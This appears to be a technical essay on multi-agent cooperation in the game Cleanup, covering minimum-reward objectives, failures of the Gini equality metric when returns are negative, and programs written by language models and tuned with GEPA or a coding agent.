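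where a is the value of the group's lowest effort, b is the cost of a player's own effort and c is a fixed payment. After each round the players learned only what the lowest effort had been.

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) lists the values for the costly version as $0.20 for a, $0.10 for b and $0.60 for c. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all players choose it, because a player who goes higher alone loses money without raising the minimum, and a player who goes lower alone loses more than they save.

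The students' first choices varied widely, but their effort then fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72 per cent had reached the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free by setting b to zero. In the first round after this change, 84 per cent chose the highest effort, and by the fifth round 96 per cent had reached it. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds.

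The decline in the costly version is a solid finding, but it depends on the conditions. In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) list several later experiments that replicated it, with groups of 6 to 14. They nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, because groups do better when effort is cheaper, when the best outcome pays more or when they play for longer. Group size also matters a great deal. Crawford reports that when the same two students played together throughout, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, although effort was costly. Even with two players, however, a high cost can reduce effort. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes a two-player version by Goeree and Holt (2001), with efforts from 110 to 170, in which players coordinated on 170 when a unit of effort cost 0.1 and chose 110 about half the time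 when it cost 0.9.

A shared minimum reward resembles the version with free effort. Each cleaning shot in Cleanup lowers an agent's individual reward, but this affects the shared reward only if that agent is the worst off, so the shared reward has no separate term for each agent's own loss. The two also have similar equilibria. With free effort, choices form an equilibrium whenever at least two players are at the lowest level, because no player can raise the minimum alone.

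Nearly all the students found the best outcome in that version. Most of them chose 7 in the first round, before any result could have taught them to, because they had worked it out from the payoff table. Agents that learn only from their rewards may not escape in the same way, even with a shared minimum. When everyone else in the group chooses 1, such an agent gets the same reward whatever it does.

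Choosing 7 was also safe, because it never pays less than a lower choice when effort is free. Cleanup has no such policy. For example, moving to the orchard does no harm when ten agents are cleaning, but it ruins the harvest when only three are.

The costly version is closer to a reward that mixes the minimum with the agent's own return. Suppose each agent receives the group's minimum plus a tenth of its own return. An agent that stops cleaning now gains 80 in reward if everyone was cleaning, and 20 if it was a fixed cleaner, so neither arrangement is an equilibrium any longer. Rotation remains one, because an agent that skips its turns lowers the minimum by more than it gains. Its own return rises by 60, which adds 6 to its reward, but the other nine agents' returns fall to about 207 on average, so the minimum drops by at least 133. Idleness is also still an equilibrium.

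The private share thus keeps the group from getting stuck with everyone cleaning, but it leaves two equilibria, one with high rewards and a safer one with low rewards. Large groups of students ended up in the safer one. Learning algorithms may do the same. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that noisy independent learners can settle on the equilibrium that is less risky when the others' choices are uncertain, even if another gives higher rewards.

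### When one program runs all ten agents

The argument so far assumes that each agent changes its policy separately. In the run that collapsed, one program controlled all ten agents, so a single edit could change the whole group's behaviour. Garrido-Merchán warns that a game in which all agents share one reward is an ordinary decision problem for a central planner, but should not be treated as one when the agents learn independently.

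*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how much this matters. Two self-driving taxis can each drive to one of two groups of passengers, and either group needs both taxis. The reward is 1 if the taxis go to the same group and 0 if they don't. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, the average reward is 0.5, and neither taxi can change that by altering its own odds, so tossing coins is an equilibrium. But if both taxis run the same program, one edit can shift both to the same 60-to-40 odds, which raises the average to 0.52.

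Emmons and colleagues also prove that if no small change to a shared policy improves the common reward, that policy is a Nash equilibrium even when agents can have separate policies. Sharing a policy can still hold agents back. If two groups of passengers each need only one taxi, two taxis with a shared policy can do no better than choose a group by a fair coin toss, because any other odds make them more likely to go to the same group. Taxis with separate policies can each come to favour a different group.

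Everyone cleaning is an equilibrium, but a shared program can leave it in small steps. If the program makes all ten agents clean for a fraction f of the time and stand still for the rest, each ends with a reward of −200 × f, so the minimum reward rises smoothly from −200 to 0 as f falls from 1 to 0. The equilibrium argument doesn't apply directly because it considers one agent changing at a time, while the program can change all ten at once.

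This path leads to idleness, and improving on idleness is harder. If each agent cleans 1 per cent of the time at random moments, three of them are at the river together on only about one step in 10,000. Almost nothing grows, and each agent loses 2 points. Random cleaning starts to earn more reward than idleness only when each agent cleans about 8 per cent of the time. Below that rate, reward in the ten-agent example falls to as much as 5 to 6 points below its idle level. The fall would be larger in a game that starts with the river too dirty for apples, since the first cleaning shots would earn nothing even if all the agents fired together.

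A better path exists if the agents use the time they save to eat. If they stagger their breaks so that about the same number are at the river at any moment, the minimum reward is −120 when each agent cleans 90 per cent of the time, 0 at 75 per cent, and 340 at 30 per cent, where the agents are rotating. Below 30 per cent, fewer than three agents are cleaning at a time and the harvest fails.

Ju and colleagues show that a planner with complete knowledge of the game faces no false peaks. They describe a policy by how often each combination of situation and action occurs. Every agent's expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the minimum is a concave function of them, and a standard solver can find the best policy efficiently. In the ten-agent example, such a planner can improve on all-cleaning by using rotation in just 1 per cent of episodes and all-cleaning in the rest, which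 raises the lowest expected return from −200 to −194.6. Cleanup has too many situations to list for a solver, but the result means that the objective itself does not keep a central planner at the collapse.

The agents in the collapsed run also scored far worse than if they had done nothing. Their U of −2.87 means that they lost an average of 287 each, so deleting the cleaning command from the program would have raised the minimum reward to about 0. The reason this didn't happen must lie in the search for a program. Gallego prints only programs from his best runs, so the explanations below are inferences.

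The search was short. It used GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly revises the instructions given to the program writer, and Gallego allowed it as many steps as his own system took. His system's two runs with the same program writer and objective took eight and nine evaluations. A smooth slope helps a search that takes many small steps, but a language model that rewrites a whole program makes a few large jumps. The scores were also noisy, so a handful of comparisons could easily mislead. In one run with the stronger program writer, the same set-up scored a minimum of 295 on one set of starting conditions and 100 on another.

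A search that ranks candidates by the minimum alone would also miss partial progress. In the ten-agent example, an edit that sends seven of the ten cleaners to the orchard raises the total by 5,400 but leaves the minimum at −200. Gallego's system discards any change that doesn't raise the score, and a prompt search with that rule would discard this edit. Here the equilibrium argument does apply to a shared program, because an edit that affects only some agent numbers leaves the other agents at the minimum. The argument can't be the whole explanation, because in the standard set-up the program writer also receives the average return and the social metrics between drafts, and these would have shown that the group was losing reward.

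The instructions seem the most likely cause. The ones that worked in Gallego's system required the program writer to make all agents share the cleaning equally, with none assigned to it permanently. They also included a formula for the shifts and a recommendation to use two or three cleaners at a time. Without the formula and the numbers, a program in which everyone always cleans fully satisfies the requirement to share equally. Gallego found that instructions to rotate, without ready-made functions to support them, led to programs that mentioned rotation but did not carry it out. GEPA can change only the instructions, so it could not add such functions.

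A small error in an otherwise sensible program could have the same effect. One of Gallego's successful programs sends all ten agents to the river when waste covers at least 40 per cent of it. Another set of instructions has everyone start cleaning when waste exceeds 22 per cent and stop when it falls below 8. A rule like this keeps the whole group cleaning until the episode ends if the agents aim badly or the stopping level is too low for them to reach. Bad programming alone can produce the collapse, as Gemma 4 26B's starting program showed.

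## What the social metrics show and what they hide

Gallego evaluated his groups with four social metrics from an earlier paper about a different game, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017). In that game, neural-network agents learn to pick apples from a shared orchard. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can use a beam to remove each other from play for 25 steps, but nothing in the game subtracts reward.

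Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number could describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, so they proposed four. With N agents, T time steps and returns R₁ to R_N, the formulas are:

- Efficiency: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T
- Equality: E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j) / (2N × (R₁ + … + R_N))
- Sustainability: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where t_i is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward
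- Peace: P = (N × T − steps that agents spent out of play) / T

The efficiency objective maximises the efficiency metric. The fraction in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It equals the average gap between two agents' returns divided by twice the average return. If no return is negative, equality ranges from 1/N, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all returns are the same.

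Sustainability (S) depends on when agents eat. If they pick apples at an even rate for 1,000 steps, S is about 500. If the orchard is bare after 100 steps, S is at most 100. Peace is the average number of agents in play. With ten agents and no hits, it is 10. One hit that removes an agent for 25 steps lowers it to 9.975.

These numbers tracked overeating well, which was the failure Perolat and colleagues were studying. After about 900 episodes of training, their agents had become so good at picking apples that they stripped the orchard halfway through the episode. Efficiency and sustainability fell together, and at the low point the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when moving at random. The agents then learned to fire at each other. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered because fewer agents were picking at any one time.

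The all-cleaning collapse is the opposite failure, in which the apples grow but nobody eats them. The 2026 version of Cleanup also subtracts reward for cleaning, so returns can be negative. Both differences cause problems for the metrics, especially equality.

### Equality in the ten-agent example

With three fixed cleaners, there are 21 pairs of a cleaner and an eater, each with a gap of about 771, and no gaps within either role. The Gini formula counts every pair twice, so the gaps add up to 32,400. Dividing this sum by 2 × 10 × 3,400 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.48, and so an equality of 0.52. That equality is close to the average of 0.55 that Gallego measured for programs that his stronger program writer produced under the efficiency objective.

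Equality is 1.00 both under rotation and when everyone cleans, because all agents within each group get the same return. But the total return is 3,400 under rotation and −2,000 when everyone cleans, and the lowest individual returns are 340 and −200.

A better formula for inequality would not separate these two groups, because all ten returns are identical within each group and any measure of how much returns differ must give its best value when they are equal. Another measure is needed to show the level of the returns.

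A similar pattern appears in the minority game, where players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side gain 1 while the rest lose 1. Ho, Chow and Chau (2004) simulated this game in *Study Of The Wealth Inequality In The Minority Game*. They found that wealth was most unequal near the point where the players coordinated best, and nearly equal when most players used the same strategies.

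If nobody cleans, every gap is 0 and so is the total. Equality is then zero divided by zero, which has no value.

### When the total is small or negative

The equality formula divides by the group's total return, so it can give extreme values when that total is close to zero, and it changes sign when the total does. The table shows this for groups in which some agents always clean and the rest eat.

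| Permanent cleaners | Total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,400 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2,800 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1,200 | −0.60 |
| 7 | 400 | −3.20 |
| 8 | −400 | 4.20 |
| 9 | −1,200 | 1.60 |
| 10 | −2,000 | 1.00 |

The gap between a cleaner and an eater stays at 800 as the number of cleaners rises from four to nine, but equality falls to −3.20, jumps to 4.20 and then drops to a perfect 1.00.

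For example, suppose nine cleaners each have a return of −200 and a tenth agent has 600. The nine pairs with a gap of 800 add up to 14,400 when counted twice. The total return is 9 × (−200) + 600 = −1,200, so the denominator is 2 × 10 × (−1,200) = −24,000 and the ratio is −0.6. Subtracting this from 1 gives a score of 1.6, which is higher than the score of 1 for perfect equality.

Equality drops below 0 when the average gap is more than twice the average return, which can happen only if some agents have negative returns. It exceeds 1 whenever the total is negative and the returns differ.

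*Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) notes that the Gini coefficient does not apply when the mean is zero and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when some values are negative. Ho and colleagues add that the ordinary coefficient is usable only if everyone's wealth is positive or everyone's is negative. When everyone's is negative, it measures how evenly the group shares its losses. For this to work, the equality formula above must use the absolute value of the total, because otherwise a group with slightly unequal losses scores slightly more than 1.

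The jump can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego suggests that too little cleaning shows up as low sustainability and too much as low equality, because the cleaners give up reward while the others eat. In the example, this holds for four to seven cleaners. With eight or more, over-cleaning is most harmful, but equality is high, so the rule gives the wrong diagnosis.

### How to read published equality scores

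*Beyond Scalar Rewards* reports that first drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had equality scores in Cleanup from −15.9 to 1.00, with an average of −3.06. The negative scores look impossible at first.

A very low equality score, such as −15.9, mainly indicates that the group's gains and losses almost cancelled out, and it doesn't require enormous gaps between agents. The group with seven cleaners has a total of 400 and an equality of −3.2. If each of its ten agents lost another 30 points, the gaps would stay the same, but the total would fall to 100 and equality to −15.8.

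One such episode can also distort an average. Four episodes with an equality of 0.5 and one with −15.9 average −2.78, which is not close to any of them. Averaging each agent's return over the episodes and then computing equality once makes this less likely, though the total return can still be near zero.

An equality score of exactly 1.00 can have several causes. The returns may be equal and positive, as under rotation, or equal and negative, as when everyone cleans. The score may also be a default value. In Gallego's test of Gemma 4 26B on Gathering, a game in which agents only pick apples and tag each other, the first program earned nothing. The equality formula then divides zero by zero, but the reported score is 1.00, so his evaluation program evidently substitutes a perfect score. According to a note under the results, equality is trivially 1.0 because all agents received near-zero reward.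 That explains the Gathering score, but the same note is attached to the Cleanup group in which each agent lost 1,000, where it doesn't apply.

It is less clear how negative totals are handled. The printed formula gives every group with a negative total an equality score of at least 1. Yet a simple learning program that Gallego ran on Cleanup for comparison had an efficiency between −0.28 and −0.06 and an average equality of 0.20. No equality score in either paper's main results is above 1. The evaluation program may ignore the sign of the total when it divides. Or it may report 1.00 for every total at or below zero, with the lower averages coming from episodes with a positive total.

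Under the second rule, the perfect equality score of the all-cleaning run in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* would not be evidence that its agents fared alike. But the averages and maxima for the two runs in that condition imply that the worst-off agent in the collapsed group had about −300, while the average was −287, so the losses were nearly equal.

The Gini function in *sangha 1.0.0*, a code library documented on docs.rs, instead returns an error if all values are zero. For Cleanup this is better than returning a perfect score, because an error prompts someone to look at the group.

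### Sustainability and peace during a collapse

Sustainability is based on the average time at which each agent receives positive rewards, so it is undefined when no agent receives any. This happens when all ten agents clean and none eat, and also when nobody cleans and no apples grow.

If a program enters 0 for an agent that never ate, the all-cleaning group gets a sustainability of 0. This signals a problem, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the apples ran out at once, when the orchard is full. If the program leaves such agents out, it has no values to average and produces an error or a blank.

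The choice also affects productive groups. With three fixed cleaners and a steady harvest, the seven eaters each have an average time of about 500. Leaving out the cleaners gives a sustainability of 500, while entering 0 for them gives 350. Entering 0 would therefore make rotation appear more sustainable than fixed cleaning, although apples grow at the same rate in both.

Low sustainability is useful for identifying groups that eat early and then run out of apples. Gallego tested a hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans. It scored 16.4 on sustainability and 0.10 on efficiency, which is consistent with a group that eats the few apples available at the start and then finds no more.

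High sustainability is less informative, because the measure ignores how much agents eat. If each of ten agents picks only one apple, on the last of 1,000 steps, sustainability is 1,000 and efficiency is 0.01. The synchronised group from the section on objectives, which cleans for 600 steps and then eats for 400, has a sustainability of about 800. Under rotation, sustainability is about 500, even though the total return is nearly three times as high.

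*Beyond Scalar Rewards* described sustainability to the program writer as long-term apple availability, but the formula measures when agents eat. The two usually agree if hungry agents pick whatever grows. They don't when everyone is at the river, because apples can then be plentiful while nobody eats them.

Peace is at its maximum in all four arrangements of the ten-agent example, because only penalty beams take agents out of play. The description that Gallego gave the program writer states that cleaning doesn't reduce peace. A group in which everyone cleans therefore has a peace of 10 out of 10, along with an equality of 1.00. Of the four metrics, only efficiency clearly shows the failure.

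### Alternatives to the standard equality score

Statisticians have proposed several corrections for negative values. The index that Ho and colleagues used, which they took from earlier work by Chen and others, changes the denominator so that the result stays between 0 and 1. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), in *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*, compare the actual gaps with those in the most unequal case they consider possible. In that case one member has all of the group's gains, another has all of its losses, and everyone else has 0. For N agents the adjusted coefficient is

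(sum of |R_i − R_j| over all i and j) / (2 × (N − 1) × (|R₁| + … + |R_N|))

The denominator sums the absolute values of the returns, so gains and losses no longer cancel. *Gini RSV*, by Raffinetti and Aimar, provides a ready-made function for the calculation.

Subtracting this coefficient from 1 gives an adjusted equality of 0.61 for three fixed cleaners and 0.67 for nine. For four to eight cleaners it stays between 0.41 and 0.52, while the original measure swings widely. But it is still 1.00 when everyone cleans, and still undefined when every return is 0. It can also be very low when losses are small. If one agent cleans alone and the other nine do nothing, that agent has all the losses and adjusted equality is 0, although only 200 points separate the agents.

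De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi (2019), in *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values*, warn that all the corrections for negative values have deficiencies. They argue that when some values are negative, the coefficient no longer measures how concentrated a quantity is among a few holders, only how much it varies relative to some maximum.

Adding a constant to every return has the same drawback here as it had for proportional fairness. For three fixed cleaners, equality is 0.70 after adding 201 and 0.88 after adding 1,000.

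The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean) has the same weakness as the Gini coefficient. It is 1.04 for three fixed cleaners and −2 for nine. A negative value makes no sense as a measure of variation, and the coefficient is undefined when the mean is zero.

A designer could skip the division and report the average gap in points between two different agents, which is 360 with three fixed cleaners, 160 with nine, and 0 under rotation, idleness and all-cleaning. This gap is always defined and easy to understand, but it can't be compared between games with different rewards.

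Another approach is to measure something that can't be negative. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) computes the Gini coefficient of the number of apples each agent eats. In one of its seven-agent groups, the coefficient was close to 0.8. A breakdown by agent showed that this was because only two agents had learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing.

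In the ten-agent example, equality of apples eaten is 0.7 with three fixed cleaners, 0.1 with nine and 1 under rotation. If everyone cleans, it is undefined because there are no apples to share. An undefined value is better than a score of 1, as long as the software doesn't replace it with 1. The measure still can't distinguish a group that only cleans from one that does nothing. It also leaves out the effort of cleaning, so an agent that eats 400 apples and fires 60 cleaning shots counts the same as one that eats 400 and fires none.

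### Measuring who cleans

The share of time each agent spends in each role is the most direct evidence about a division of labour. In the ten-agent example, every agent spends 30 per cent of its time cleaning under rotation, while with fixed cleaners each agent spends either all of its time cleaning or none.

How to measure this depends on the game. Counting cleaning shots is simple, but a full-time cleaner in the ten-agent example fires on only one step in five. Time spent at the river is a better measure, although it also counts idle agents.

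The amount of waste removed is a poor substitute for either. In the 2018 version of Cleanup, new waste appears at most about 500 times in an episode. Three cleaners who keep up with it remove nearly as much as ten could, so a group in which everyone cleans would look about the same on this measure as a group with three cleaners.

Measuring how evenly agents share the cleaning isn't enough on its own either. The effective number of cleaners, which Guo and colleagues tracked, would be 10 both under rotation and when everyone cleans all the time, because agents share the work equally in both cases. The average share of time spent cleaning would distinguish the two, since it would be 30 per cent under rotation and 100 per cent when everyone cleans all the time.

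### Telling the failures apart

The next table shows the social metrics for the main types of success and failure, calculated from the numbers in the ten-agent example with the equality formula as printed. Sustainability is averaged over only the agents that eat, and peace is 10 in every row.

| Pattern | U | Lowest return | Equality | Sustainability | Average time cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
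| Nobody cleans | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 0% |
| Too few cleaners (two) | −0.4 | −200 | 1.80 | Undefined | 20% |
| Productive but unequal (three fixed) | 3.4 | −200 | 0.52 | About 500 | 30% |
| Rotation | 3.4 | 340 | 1.00 | About 500 | 30% |
| Too many cleaners (eight) | −0.4 | −200 | 4.20 | About 500 | 80% |
| Everyone cleans | −2.0 | −200 | 1.00 | Undefined | 100% |

The columns for efficiency, the lowest return and the average time spent cleaning are enough to tell all these patterns apart, and all three are needed. Fixed cleaners look the same as rotation without the lowest return, and a group with two cleaners looks the same as one with eight without the time spent cleaning. Efficiency distinguishes a group whose three cleaners hit the waste from one whose three cleaners keep missing it. The cleaners in both groups spend the same time at the river, and the lowest return is the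 same, but the second group has no harvest.

Efficiency and the lowest return also need a benchmark, and the simplest is a group of agents that do nothing. In Cleanup such a group scores 0 on both measures, so the comparison needs no extra runs. A group that rotates cleaning beats this benchmark on both measures, while a group with fixed cleaners beats it on efficiency but falls below it on the lowest return. A group that falls below it on both did worse than doing nothing, whatever its equality score, and the time spent cleaning then indicates whether it needs more cleaners or fewer.

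Where cleaning is free, a group that only cleans scores the same as an idle one, so matching the idle benchmark should also count as a failure. Only the time spent cleaning the river distinguishes these two groups of ten agents.

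## Programs written by language models under a minimum-reward objective

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (May 2026), Gallego asked whether a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run software) could improve the set-up in which another language model writes programs for Cleanup. For comparison, he also tried an existing method that changes only the written instructions. He came across the all-cleaning collapse in one of these comparison runs.

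### Writing and scoring a program

The set-up comes from Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, which prints the instructions in full. A language model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a description of the game and writes a Python function that chooses an agent's action. The game calls this function for each of the ten agents on every step.

A syntax checker rejects code that tries to do things like open files or use the network, and a 50-step trial catches crashes. If a program fails either check, the program writer receives the error message and tries again, up to three times. A program that passes both plays five full episodes with different random starting conditions. The program writer then receives its code and the results, and writes a better version. It repeats this revision step three times in the standard set-up.

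The starting instructions set high reward per agent as the goal. They list what a program may read, such as the positions of agents, apples and waste, and provide some ready-made functions, mainly for finding shortest paths. None of them deals with cleaning, so the program writer has to work out where an agent should stand and which way it should point the beam. The instructions also include one complete example program, which sends an agent to the nearest apple and never makes it clean.

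First drafts vary widely under these instructions. Sonnet's first drafts in March, written before anyone had asked for a high minimum, had a U between −7.90 and 0.93. At −7.90, each agent loses an average of 790 points per episode, far more than in the collapsed run. The agents must have either fired the cleaning beam most of the time or hit each other about 155 times with the penalty beam, which takes 51 points from the group per hit.

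### Two ways to improve the set-up

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced the comparison method, GEPA. It keeps a pool of candidate instructions, starting with only the originals. In each round, it picks a candidate and tries it on a few tasks. A language model then reads the instructions, a record of what happened, the score and any comments from the evaluation, and proposes new wording. If the new wording scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the larger set.

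Always revising the current best candidate can stop producing improvements, so GEPA picks the one to revise from candidates that do best on at least one task. On six language tasks, including question answering and mathematics, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6 per cent on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

GEPA is designed to learn from detailed records, but in March Gallego gave its reflecting model only the score, for three rounds with five test episodes per candidate, to keep the comparison with his own system fair. If he kept this arrangement in May, the reflecting model in the collapsed run received only a very low score and no description of what the agents had done. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about how GEPA would perform with a full description of each episode.

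The coding agent in Gallego's own system was Claude Opus 4.6. It could edit the instructions, the feedback the program writer got between drafts, the library of ready-made functions, and settings such as the number of drafts and test episodes. After each edit, it ran the whole program-writing process and received the resulting program's score. It kept the edit if the score beat the best so far and otherwise restored the previous version.

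Gallego ran this system twice on Cleanup for each combination of program writer and objective, which makes eight runs. He ran it four more times on Gathering, using only the efficiency objective. Across the twelve runs, the coding agent made 93 attempts to improve the score and kept 47 of them.

### The collapsed run

The next table shows the results on Cleanup. Gallego publishes the mean and the best value for each condition. Each condition had two runs, so the other run's value can be calculated from these two figures. The brackets list both runs from higher to lower, so the first values in two columns may come from different runs.

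| System | Program writer | Objective | U | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Gemini | None added | 1.93 | −159 |
| Unmodified | Sonnet | None added | 0.86 | −151 |
| GEPA | Gemini | Efficiency | 1.34 (1.37, 1.31) | −149 (−126, −172) |
| GEPA | Gemini | Minimum reward | 1.76 (2.76, 0.76) | 143 (245, 41) |
| GEPA | Sonnet | Efficiency | 1.04 (1.20, 0.88) | −164 (−126, −202) |
| GEPA | Sonnet | Minimum reward | −0.63 (1.60, −2.87) | −147 (6, −300) |
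| Coding agent | Gemini | Efficiency | 3.20 (3.25, 3.15) | −211 (−182, −240) |
| Coding agent | Gemini | Minimum reward | 3.16 (3.19, 3.13) | 290 (296, 284) |
| Coding agent | Sonnet | Efficiency | 3.12 (3.14, 3.10) | −196 (−146, −246) |
| Coding agent | Sonnet | Minimum reward | 2.57 (2.93, 2.21) | 179 (200, about 155) |

The collapse happened in one of the two GEPA runs with Sonnet and the minimum-reward objective, which ended with a U of −2.87, an equality of 1.00 and a lowest return of −300. The lowest return of 6 must belong to the other run, which had a U of 1.60 and an equality of 0.54, because it would exceed the collapsed run's average return of −287.

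One GEPA run brought the worst-off agent's reward just above zero, and the other left it about twice as far below zero as in the unmodified set-up. The mean of the two runs, −147, is close to the unmodified set-up's −151, even though both runs ended far from that value.

Agents that stood still would have scored 0, which is higher than the minimum reward in the collapsed run, in the unmodified set-up with either program writer, and in each of the eight runs that aimed for efficiency. The example program in the starting instructions would also have beaten the collapsed program, because its agents never fire a beam and so lose no reward.

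GEPA's low final score is odd, because it keeps the original instructions in its pool and returns the candidate with the highest score. The original instructions may also have scored very badly in this run. The average of −151 comes from programs that Sonnet had revised several times, and its first drafts were often much worse. Or the chosen instructions may have scored well during the search but led to a worse program in the final test, since the same instructions can produce a different program each time.

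The losses suggest that each agent fired the cleaning beam about 287 times, or on nearly three steps in ten, if it ate nothing and fired no penalty beams. That is a little more than the worst-off agents in the efficiency runs, which lost between 146 and 246. All ten agents seem to have been following an ordinary cleaning routine, walking and turning between shots. If waste appears at the rate of the 2018 game, at most one new patch every two steps, most of their roughly 2,870 combined shots hit nothing. Learning more about their behaviour would require the program itself.

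When Gemini wrote the programs, the same method and objective produced lowest returns of 245 and 41 in two runs. The better run had a U of 2.76 and an equality of 0.96, close to the coding agent's best results. A minimum-reward objective and a prompt optimiser together are therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

One of the four GEPA runs under the minimum-reward objective collapsed, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. None of the four GEPA runs that aimed for efficiency collapsed, but with so few runs this could easily be luck.

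GEPA's results varied more under the minimum-reward objective. With each program writer, the better run had a higher U than either of the efficiency runs, and the worse run had a lower U than both. A plausible reason is that fairness requires a more complicated program, which benefits the whole group when it works but does worse than a simple division between cleaners and eaters when it fails.

### Rotation by agent number and time

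The coding agent got the worst-off agent above 150 in all four of its minimum-reward runs. In three of them, it told the program writer to rotate the cleaning.

For the best of these runs, with Gemini as the program writer, the instructions grew from 165 lines to 325. The new text includes the shift formula, the ban on permanent cleaners, and an example in which eight agents earn 200 each and two lose 100 each, so the score, which is the minimum reward, is −100.

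The program that Gemini wrote divides the episode into shifts of 50 steps, numbered from 0. The agents also have numbers, from 0 to 9. An agent's role in each shift is

role = (agent number + shift number) mod 10

where "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. Agents in roles 1, 4 and 8 clean, and the rest eat. On every shift the ten agents fill the ten roles, so exactly three are cleaning.

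Agent 3, for example, starts in role 3 and moves up one role with each shift.

| Steps | Role of agent 3 | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 3 | Eats |
| 50–99 | 4 | Cleans the middle third of the river |
| 100–249 | 5, 6, 7 | Eats |
| 250–299 | 8 | Cleans the bottom third |
| 300–399 | 9, 0 | Eats |
| 400–449 | 1 | Cleans the top third |
| 450–499 | 2 | Eats |

At step 500 the agent is back in role 3 and the cycle repeats. By the end of the episode, every agent has cleaned for 300 steps and eaten for 700, the same shares as under rotation in the ten-agent example. In the actual game, the worst-off agent ended with 296 and the average agent with 319.

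The formula in the instructions would have put the cleaning roles next to each other, so an agent would have cleaned for three shifts in a row. Gemini spaced these roles out, which reduces walking. Each eating role covers one of seven horizontal bands of the orchard, ordered from top to bottom. An agent that has been picking apples near the top moves to the top of the river, and one near the bottom moves to the bottom of the river. Only the step from role 9 to role 0 takes an agent from one end of the map to the other.

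The program also has a cleaner fire only if the beam would hit at least two patches of waste, because each shot deducts 1 point however much it removes. Otherwise the cleaner moves to a better position.

Sonnet wrote a similar program in one of its two runs. Two agents clean at a time, again in 50-step shifts, so each is on duty for 20 per cent of the episode. They fire only if they can hit at least three patches of waste, and they stop cleaning when waste covers 4 per cent of the river or less. The eaters move between five zones of the orchard, changing every 200 steps. If waste reaches 40 per cent, all ten agents clean until it falls.

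That program had a U of 2.93 and a lowest return of about 155. The average agent therefore earned 293, nearly twice as much as the worst-off one. Equal time on duty doesn't guarantee equal reward, because an agent may have to fire more often on some shifts than on others, and some zones may have fewer apples when the agent arrives.

Rotation on a timetable requires a step counter, which the starting instructions don't mention. Gallego's March printing of the list of things a program may read doesn't include one, and the instructions forbid using anything else. The coding agent could read the software, and it wrote new instructions telling the program writer to use the game's internal counter. GEPA could also rewrite the instructions, but its reflecting model would have had to guess that the counter existed. This may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

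The programs also rely on seeing the whole map. An agent that sees only a small part of it, like those of Hughes and colleagues, could follow the timetable if it had a number and a clock, but it couldn't tell what share of the river was covered in waste. Gallego acknowledges that these strategies depend on features of a small grid-world and may not carry over to settings where agents see less.

### Switching together according to the waste level

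In the other minimum-reward run with Sonnet, the coding agent never wrote a rotation formula. The example from that run is the rule, mentioned earlier, that sends all ten agents to the river when waste rises above 22 per cent and back to the orchard when it falls below 8 per cent.

The gap between the two levels prevents constant switching. With a single level of, say, 15 per cent, the agents would clear a little waste, leave, and turn back as soon as a few new patches appeared. With two levels, they clear much of the waste before they leave. The program must store the group's current mode, because at 15 per cent the agents could be in either one.

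This arrangement is fair because all the agents do the same thing at the same time. It doesn't require agent numbers or a clock. Its lowest return was 200, higher than in Sonnet's rotation run, and its equality was 0.97.

It was also less productive, with a U of about 2.21 (calculated by subtraction) compared with 2.93 for the rotation program. Nobody picks apples while the whole group is at the river, and ten agents lose time walking each way. The program still ranks higher than the rotation program under the minimum-reward objective because its worst-off agent earned about 45 points more, even though its average agent earned about 72 points less.

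A synchronised rule would have been easier for GEPA to find than a timetable, because it needs only the waste level as input. A faulty synchronised rule could therefore plausibly have caused the collapse, though this is unconfirmed.

### Fixed cleaners and the measured cost of fairness

Under the efficiency objective, the coding agent's instructions led to permanent cleaners in all four runs. The best program, written by Gemini, sets the number of cleaners according to the waste level and always assigns the lowest-numbered agents to clean.

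| Share of river covered in waste | Agents that clean |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 0 and 1 |
| 5–15% | 0 to 2 |
| 15–25% | 0 to 4 |
| 25–35% | 0 to 6 |
| Above 35% | All ten |

The program always assigns agents 0 and 1 to clean, and has agents 7, 8 and 9 clean only in an emergency. It had a U of 3.25, the highest of any run on Cleanup, and its worst-off agent lost 182 points. Like Sonnet's rotation program, it sends everyone to the river when waste is high. Successful programs normally have all ten agents clean for a while, so this is a problem only if the agents don't stop.

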